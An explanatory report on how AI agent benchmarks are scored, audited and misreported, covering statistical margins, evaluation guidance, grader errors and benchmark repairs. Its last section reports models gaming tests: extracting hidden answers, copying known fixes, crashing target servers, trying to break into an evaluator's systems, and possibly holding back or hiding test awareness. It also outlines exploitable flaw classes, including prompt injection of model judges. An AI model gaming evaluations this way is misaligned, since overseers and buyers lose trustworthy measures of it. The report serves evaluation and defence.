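In its comment on NIST's draft guideline, Princeton University argued that repeated runs should be a basic requirement for testing agents, not an optional setting. Its researchers ran each task five times. They pointed out that one agent can fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average score fails different tasks on each run. A retailer could give a clerk the tasks that the first agent always fails, but it would not know which of the second agent's refunds to check.

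### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

The advertised 80% could mean that the agent passes 80% of the firm's 500 tasks, or that it would pass 80% of all the similar tasks the firm might have written. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

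The two usually have about the same estimate but different margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the agent's varying performance on each task. For generalised accuracy, the selection of tasks adds more. Suppose the agent always passes 250 of the firm's tasks and has a 60% chance on each of the other 250. Its average is still 80%, and the 95% margins are as follows:

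| Runs per task | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 points |

More runs shrink the first margin toward zero, because the firm can measure more precisely how often the agent passes each task. They can't eliminate the second, because even unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks don't show how the agent would handle tasks the firm left out. To reduce that margin further, the firm has to write more tasks.

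The usual standard error formula gives the 3.5 points in the first row, so it suits generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully claim the better benchmark score without good evidence that its model is better at the kind of work the benchmark tests.

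Keller and colleagues also tried a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance P of a correct answer follows from the difference:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

For example, a system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. The chance is about 60% at difficulty 1 and about 92% at difficulty −1. The evaluator uses the whole table of results to estimate the abilities, the difficulties and how widely the difficulties vary.

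Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three sets of questions. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from the simple average, but with narrower intervals. It also revealed patterns that can't be seen in an average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. An evaluator can use such estimates to find suspicious questions, since a question that every strong model gets wrong may have a wrong answer key.

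The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one of word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on any one table problem were more consistent than on any one logic question, but they varied more from problem to problem. This is close to Princeton's distinction between agents that fail on the same tasks and agents that fail unpredictably.

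The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed. NIST says evaluators can check some of these against the data. But the three benchmarks consisted of questions rather than long tasks with tools, so it is less clear how well the method would work for agents. None of these intervals accounts for differences between the mock shop and the retailer's own shop.

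### Official guidance on testing

NIST's draft guideline from January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, divides testing into three stages: choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version yet. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, and NIST's list of news from its AI centre in early December included no final text. By then the centre had started on another kind of test, which measures how much AI improves people's ability to do things. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about this on 24 November.

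At the start of the first stage of AI 800-2, evaluators should record what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it, Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. For the retailer, a test on refunds under a similar policy would give more direct evidence than a test on airline bookings. NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with answers that a grader can verify, and less suitable for subjective work or work that people and AI do together.

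The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steered home buyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the group concluded that the highest-stakes decisions were about what to measure, because a well-run test of the wrong thing can miss the most serious harm. The group also had practical trouble with the model it used as a grader. If the company behind a judge model withdraws it, the evaluation stops working, and later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

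In the second stage, evaluators design the test procedure, write the code, run it and look for bugs. The Box Commons, a small organisation that works on AI standards, praised the coverage of agents in NIST's draft in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The draft covers scaffolds, budgets for time, money and text, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. The Box Commons also pointed out that NIST had not said how often to repeat a test or which changes to an agent should prompt a new one.

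Evaluators have to decide whether every model should use the same scaffold. A common scaffold makes the comparison more controlled, but it may suit some models better than others. Letting each developer supply its own scaffold better shows what each model can do at its best, but the score then also depends on how much effort the developer put into the scaffold. NAAIMES recommends always scoring models the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to learn what each model can do. A buyer of a finished agent would usually want it tested with the seller's own scaffold.

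The third stage covers statistics, sharing and claims. According to Smith, NIST recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals, and not claiming more than the benchmark can support. NIST also describes releasing transcripts, the full logs of what agents did, as an emerging practice. Princeton University strongly supported this, because its researchers had used transcripts from τ-bench to look for broken rules. The most common violation across all the models they tested was a wrong charge or refund, which the retailer would want to know about but could not learn from a pass rate.

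NAAIMES brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of practices and open questions in February, and the full guide followed in July. NAAIMES wrote the guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The guide does not cover agent tests and instead refers readers to NIST's draft and to research on agents.

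Its most specific advice is about tuning, the process of adjusting prompts and settings until a model does its best. If the firm tunes the prompt on the same tasks that it uses for the final score, it may end up with a prompt that suits those tasks and no others. NAAIMES therefore suggests a three-way split:

- two to five tasks for early experiments
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning
- 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning

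These shares are a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES says that a very large benchmark would not need so many tasks for tuning. The split makes the score less precise. If the firm kept 125 of its 500 tasks for the final score, the margin of error for a score of 80% would double from 3.5 points to 7. A small benchmark may not have enough tasks both to tune an agent properly and to measure it precisely.

NAAIMES may later publish guidance that is more useful to buyers of agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says NAAIMES's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Members had already run a joint exercise on how to test agents.

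### Four launch scores in September 2026

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week of one another in September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the scores in their announcements. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, the figures were:

| Model | Developer | Published DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
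| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

These results don't establish a ranking with Meta on top, because nobody tested the four models in one controlled experiment. The companies only partly disclosed their test conditions, which sometimes differed materially. Chance also makes close scores hard to rank. Even under identical conditions, an evaluator who had only the two totals would need about 5,000 tasks to separate 75.4% from 73.7% with 95% confidence.

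The companies' comparison tables also mixed results from several sources. Google and Meta said they took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table contained some of the same sequences of figures as Anthropic's, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying. He does not object to companies quoting a published score if they name the source and the conditions match. He is concerned that a company may test its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, then compare the score with older or less carefully tuned results for its rivals.

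AutomationBench, another test of agents, shows how large the differences can be:

| Model | Score in Anthropic's announcement | Score in Meta's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both reported a higher score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if you compare Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead by almost 20 points. Comparing scores from different announcements can therefore reverse a ranking that is the same in both announcements.

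Marie attributes gaps of this size to some combination of the benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budgets and scoring. The published figures don't show how much each contributed, but the scaffold alone can change a score substantially. Marie cites SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with no change to the model, more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the four DeepSWE scores.

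### What a report should disclose

The retailer could interpret the advertised 80% if the seller published a short description of the test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record most of the necessary details, including the model version, host, prompts, settings and full logs. For the refund test, a minimum report might look like this:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 1.2, all 500 tasks |
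| Model and host | Exact model version, hosted by its developer |
| Scaffold | Name, version and full prompt |
| Tools and internet access | Six shop tools, no internet |
| Limits and reasoning | 50 tool calls, 10 minutes and $1 per run, medium reasoning |
| Attempts and aggregation | Five runs per task, with the average taken over all runs |
| Crashed runs | 15 of 2,500, counted as failures |
| Tuning | Prompt tuned on 100 separate tasks |
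| Grader | A program that checks the final database, with its version |
| Result | 80%, plus or minus 2.2 points at 95% confidence |
| Rivals' scores | From the same firm with the same settings, or copied from a named source |

The firm should also publish the result for each task, so that others can compare agents task by task and recalculate the score if someone later finds a faulty task.

Developers have often failed to provide this much. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard reporting format, describes how hard it was to gather consistent details about the evaluation of three popular models. It mainly argues that developers should treat such reporting as part of a responsible release rather than as marketing.

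Evaluators have good reasons to keep some information private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out general principles for disclosure, which UK AISI summarises as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details that could help people misuse AI or that could leak test material into training data. The testing firm could follow that advice by publishing its settings and results while keeping some tasks secret.

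A seller may also regard its scaffold as a trade secret. It can still disclose the version, tools, limits and cost per task without publishing the prompt.

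## Tasks and graders that mark agents wrongly

A seller could disclose everything about its refund test and still publish a misleading score. The margin of 2.2 points accounts only for chance, not for flawed tasks or grading errors. Audits of well-known benchmarks have found both problems.

### Two ways for a mark to mislead

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can do each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* if the grader records a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

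OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes one about the computer's battery percentage. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the virtual machine used for the test had no battery data. An agent that fails the task is rightly marked as failing, but the task is invalid because the failure reveals nothing about the agent's skill.

WebArena, a set of tasks on mock websites, shows the other problem, a sound task with a wrongly marked answer. The task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the language model acting as grader passed it.

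A *false positive* is a pass for a task the agent didn't do, and a *false negative* is a fail for a task it did. A better grader would fix the airport question but not the battery task, because the virtual machine has no battery.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published their Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. They gathered 78 benchmarks, made up of those that eight large AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025 and some that had won academic awards. From these they chose 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on the good practices and known faults of those 17, advice from software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

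The checklist has three parts. Ten checks cover task validity, such as whether the environment is clean before each task, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a reference solution passes. The checks on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. Another 13 checks cover reporting, such as whether the developers published their code, measured statistical uncertainty and tried an agent that does nothing.

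The team then applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks, with one point for each check that a benchmark met. On the project's web page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they give the results as percentages of the checks that applied:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92 |
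| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Serve customers | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Use desktop software | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Build features and fix bugs | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real code | 100 | 50 | 31 |
| BIRD | Turn questions into database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 |
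| WebArena | Use websites | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. These counts include both serious faults and missing documentation. MLE-bench, for example, fell short on task validity only because its prompt did not state the versions of tools such as Python.

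The experiments on individual benchmarks are stronger evidence. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, for example because the ticket is non-refundable. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where GPT-4o passed 35%. The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so it would still score 38% if it had to pass each airline task eight times out of eight.

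SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but the files could be overwritten without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark some of them had built in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader only searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

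Trial runs exposed a second fault. Agents kept passing a task that required them to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves over the test's internal network. Success rates fell by 10% once the team blocked that route.

### How each kind of grader errs

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models examined every run, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The review found that 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%) had been wrongly marked as failures. In 16 of these, the agent had succeeded but the grader failed it, and the other seven came from broken tasks. The error rate varied with what the grader checked.

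**String matching** compares the agent's words with a reference answer. A grader that requires an exact match can reject a correct answer in a different form, such as "$54.04" when the reference is "54.04". A grader that only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer can pass "the refund is not 54.04", or an agent that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that printed τ-bench's whole database would pass 40% of the airline tasks.

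WebArena's graders passed some wrong answers and failed some right ones. Zhu and colleagues estimated that loose string matching and an unreliable model judge inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. But Dong and colleagues found that 5 of the 23 WebArena failures they reviewed were successes, including a correct list of five book recommendations. Such errors can partly cancel out in the average score but still mislead a developer about which tasks its agent can do. An evaluator can check for them by giving the grader several wordings of the right answer, a denial of it, and a long list that happens to contain it.

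**Unit tests** run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results, so they can miss a bug that shows up only on other inputs. For example, Seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts, had a bug in how it handled missing data. SWE-bench's test used data with values missing from the same rows of the variables x and y. One agent's patch passed, although it produced an error whenever x and y had different numbers of missing values. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct code, and audits of SWE-bench have found both faults.

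KernelBench tested code on randomly generated numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data, so code that would break on other layouts could pass. A few tasks had the same answer for any input. In one, the program had to average a set of shares that always add up to 1, so it could ignore its input and return a constant. Zhu and colleagues asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to find flaws in a sample of programs and write new tests, then checked the tests by hand. The new tests showed that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

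Evaluators can measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. High coverage would not have exposed the constant answer, since the tests could run every line and still get the expected number. Testing a deliberately wrong program would have exposed it.

**State comparison** checks the database, files or settings that the agent leaves behind. An agent cannot easily pass by merely claiming success, but designers may not foresee every acceptable result. In OSWorld, 8 of the 57 failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed were valid solutions that had been marked wrong. They found no such errors among 24 failures from WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, but with so few runs, the true share of failures marked wrongly there could be as high as about 14%.

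A grader that checks only the expected change can also miss damage elsewhere. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 tasks in which this can happen. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket. A grader that looked only for the reply would pass this run. τ-bench checks the whole database, so it would catch an agent that refunded the right order and then cancelled another.

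**A language model used as a judge** can accept different wordings and assess work that has no single right answer, but it can also misapply its instructions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives several examples. One rule required an agent to read a file before editing it, but the judge treated a file the agent had just created as already known. Another judge rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English, although that was not the rule it was supposed to apply.

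The usual check is to compare a sample of the judge's marks with human ones, but overall agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. People had marked 43 of the 50 as wrong, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them 86% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is still a good result, but people had marked only seven answers as correct, and the judge marked one of those as wrong.

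A grader can be tested on runs whose correct mark is known. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of four benchmarks this way before relying on them. For SWE-bench Verified, they used the reference fix, an empty fix, and the reference fix with one of its added lines removed. For a later version of τ-bench, they cut the last database change from an agent's run. They also removed checks from the grader one at a time to see whether any of the runs would reveal the missing check, and repeated the marking three times. A firm testing refund agents could do much the same with a correct refund, a run that stops just before payment, and a run where the agent does nothing.

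Reviewers also need rules for overturning a mark. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) trusted the state of the website most, then screenshots, then the agent's own notes. They changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably met the requirements. But they reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. Dong and colleagues also reviewed no passes, so their audit cannot show how often the five benchmarks wrongly passed an agent.

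### Correcting a score for grader error

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, it can calculate how far the errors move the score. Let s be the share of tasks that the agent really did. FN is the share of those that the grader fails, and FP is the share of the remaining tasks that it passes. Then:

observed rate = s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP

Suppose an agent really completes half of 500 refund tasks, and the grader has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20%. The marks would be:

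| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the task | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Agent did not do the task | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

The published score would be 275 out of 500, or 55%, when the true rate is 50%. The same grader would give 20% to an agent that failed every task and 90% to one that did them all correctly. It would also shrink a real gap of 10 points between two agents to 7.

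To recover the true rate, the evaluator solves for s:

s = (observed rate − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Here that gives (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 50%. The division also widens the margin of error, from 4.4 points to 6.2 in this example, even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. If the two rates add up to nearly 1, the grader's marks are almost unrelated to the agent's work and the correction is useless.

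The error rates are estimates, often from small samples. The judge that missed one of seven correct answers had a false negative rate of 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 51%. Given that judge's false positive rate of about 2%, correcting an observed score of 55% gives 55% at the low end of the interval and an impossible score of more than 100% at the high end.

A grader's error rates can also differ between agents. If the grader more often accepts wrong answers written in one agent's style, that agent's false positive rate will be higher, and correcting its score with another agent's rate could rank the two in the wrong order.

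It's also easy to put the wrong number into the formula. Dong and colleagues' 15.3% is the share of recorded failures that were wrong, whereas FN is the share of real successes that the grader failed. In the table above, FN is 10%, and 25 of the 225 recorded failures, or 11%, are wrong. If the agent had really done 90% of the tasks, the same grader, still with an FN of 10%, would have recorded 85 failures, and 45 of them, or 53%, would be wrong.

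Zhu and colleagues' own example shows how much the direction of the correction matters. They estimated that 11.65% of BIRD's reference answers were wrong and recalculated its leaderboard as e + (1 − 2e) × observed rate, where e is 11.65%. This is the first formula with FN and FP both equal to e, but it uses the observed rate where the true rate belongs. It lowers the top score from 74.9% to about 69%, whereas solving the first formula for the true rate raises it to about 82%. Their version holds only if recorded passes and recorded failures are equally likely to be wrong. Under that assumption, an agent recorded as failing every task would get a corrected score of 11.65%.

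Even the 11.65% is doubtful. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks that found errors in 34%. Setting e to 34% would correct the top score to an impossible 128%, so the faulty tasks cannot all be reversing the agent's mark. A buyer would be safer trying a range of plausible error rates and checking whether the agent is still good enough at the worst of them.

### What has been repaired

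Sierra's τ³-Bench includes more than 75 task fixes, which removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions and dropped impossible constraints. Yao and colleagues' code page credits the fixes to the analysis in *SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025). Zhu's team also released a patch to stop an agent that does nothing from scoring 38% on the original benchmark, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*.

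Sierra's repair may not have completely fixed that flaw. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still marks airline tasks by checking the final database and any required output. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass an airline task if the right response is to refuse and the answer key requires no particular words. Sierra added a model judge for most retail tasks, but only 40 of those 112 tasks include statements about the conversation for it to check.

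Princeton University simply dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks. According to its *Benchmark* page for the clean version, some were impossible because they involved dates that had already passed. Only 26 tasks remain, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

WebArena has had a more thorough overhaul. For *WebArena Verified*, reviewers audited all 812 tasks, replaced the substring matching and added checks of the websites' underlying data. Agents now report a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where the old version accepted a catch-all "N/A", according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation. The changes cut false negatives by about 11% for the one agent the team tested.

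Repairs to the other benchmarks are less complete. Zhu's team found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and released a patch. But Dong and colleagues audited runs from a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, and 10 of those 57 failures were still marked wrongly. BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks in the *SALUS* sample when they updated the benchmark in November 2025.

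Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* corrected many tasks whose outputs barely depended on their inputs. Evaluators can also choose to test with a wider variety of random numbers, but this is off by default. The option changes the values in the data, while Zhu and colleagues had also objected to the fixed sizes and memory layouts.

Some faults have no agreed correction. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) repairs a benchmark of data-processing tasks. The graders had treated "true" and 1 as different answers, which was easy to fix. But when experts reviewed 30 columns of data with disputed answer keys, pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time on average, so the team deleted those columns.

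### Who should fill in the checklist

A benchmark's developers know it best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to the benchmark it introduces and reports one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. It backs its answers with specific measures, such as a separate agent that does the scoring on data hidden from the agent under test. Readers can't tell from the answers alone whether those measures work. For instance, one check is whether developers have looked for weaknesses in trial runs, and a team that looked carelessly could honestly report finding none.

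Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist inconsistently. They describe the idle agent as a failure of task validity in τ-bench, yet on their score sheet they gave τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducted the points under outcome validity. They criticise WebArena for not validating its model judge, but gave it the point for doing so. Cybench, whose first author is also on Zhu's team, received full marks for both kinds of validity. Those marks may well be fair, but the shared author is a reason to want a second reviewer.

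Agent developers have a different conflict of interest when they repair a benchmark before testing their own agents on it. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five model judges and corrected some tasks by hand. The changes were reasonable, and the team also ran a comparison without the manual corrections. But a score on the altered benchmark is not comparable with a rival's score on the original.

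Automated audits offer a cheap outside check on benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses a language model to flag suspected defects and rate their severity and its own confidence in them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested another automated auditor on 498 BIRD tasks, at 44 cents per task. The auditor flagged 274 tasks, and people confirmed that 228 of them were faulty. The other 46 were false alarms, so people still have to review what the auditor finds.

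A self-completed checklist is most useful when an outsider can rerun the tests its answers cite. The easiest test to rerun is probably one that scores an agent that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA had reported a similar baseline, using a plain search engine. A retailer could ask the seller for the do-nothing agent's score on the refund test, or ask the testing firm to run it.

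## High scores without doing the task

An agent that does nothing passes only the tasks where doing nothing happens to count as success, but an agent trying to get a high score may look for weaknesses in the test. On some benchmarks, it could pass nearly every task without doing any of them. The people who build and sell the agent can also inflate its score.

The seller's advertised 80% on the refund test may overstate how well the agent handles refunds. The agent may have found the file with the expected final database and copied it, although nobody told it to. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The seller's engineers may have tuned the agent to the benchmark, for example by adding special instructions for the kettle returns that often appear in it. Or the seller may have run the test ten times and published only the best result.

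One score can involve more than one of these, as when a model exploits a test and its developer publishes the result. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's history.

### How often agents exploit tests

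In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on what METR did with the runs that involved cheating:

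| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. In one task, the model used trial submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. OpenAI's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported, but that statement does not say how often this happened.

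The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did publish cheating rates for its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden flag by attacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI used another language model to search the logs for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested this way attempted to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so it has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

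AISI counted attempts to cheat, many of which fail. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and it knows of no case where undetected cheating raised a published score. A failed attempt can still be alarming. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

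In late 2025, NIST searched its old test logs for cheating and counted only the cases that led to a success. It divided these into *solution contamination*, where the model gets the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. In NIST's internal version of CVE-Bench, the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability, but some models instead crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack. The grader passed them because the server was down.

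Published rates vary enormously, partly because evaluators divide by different things:

| Evaluator | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Runs that succeeded by disabling checks | At least 0.2% |
| NIST, 2025 | CVE-Bench, internal version | Runs that succeeded by crashing the server | At least 4.8% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
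| Cursor, June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| METR, early 2026 | Early version of MirrorCode | Attempts that included reward hacking | About 80% |

The last two figures come from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. METR's 80% is for Claude Opus 4.6 on one unfinished set of tasks. A buyer cannot treat any of these figures as a model's general cheating rate, because the rate depends heavily on which shortcuts a test leaves open.

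It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and thinks training methods matter as well as capability. Rogero found the evidence conflicts. In Cursor's tests, more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, more capable models hacked less.

The newest models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report in December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that a fall in detected misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the rate of detected misbehaviour with the results of a check that the models could not anticipate.

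An agent that recognises a test can also distort its score by behaving differently from how it would in real use. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says capable models may hold back on evaluations. Evaluators cannot rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may just mention them less.

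### What agents could exploit

Cheating rates measure how often agents cheated in past runs. Wang, Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to find out how agents could cheat. In May 2026 they introduced BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark before anyone uses it to test a model.

They began with past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw. Each has a fairly standard remedy:

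| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading | Grade in a separate, clean environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Remove it from every place the agent can read |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplied | Treat submissions as data, or run them in a sealed sandbox |
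| Prompt injection of a model judge | Text in the agent's answer persuades the judge to give a higher mark | Separate the answer from the judge's instructions and try hostile answers |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right keywords | Require a structured answer and check all of it |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The agent can meet an easier condition than the task requires | Check the whole requirement and try deliberately wrong solutions |
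| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a report that the agent could have altered | Produce the result again where the agent has no access |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | Take those powers away |

Some of these flaws are the accidental grading errors that earlier audits found, and an agent can exploit them to raise its score. Several small flaws can also combine into a large one. For example, internet access may be harmless by itself, but it lets an agent look up the answers if they are online.

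Wang, Li and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, the handling of inputs, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh asks benchmark designers to try some attacks before release. Going through the questions by hand takes time for every new benchmark and every revision, so the team built BenchJack to do it automatically. An audit has three stages:

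1. **Reconnaissance.** BenchJack sets up the benchmark and maps how it works, including every point where the grader reads something the agent can change. In the refund test, that might be the database or a log file.
2. **Flaw scan.** It searches the code and the individual tasks for the eight classes of flaw. Ordinary code-scanning tools find some of them, such as places where the grader runs outside code, but faults in the scoring logic need the coding agent's judgement.
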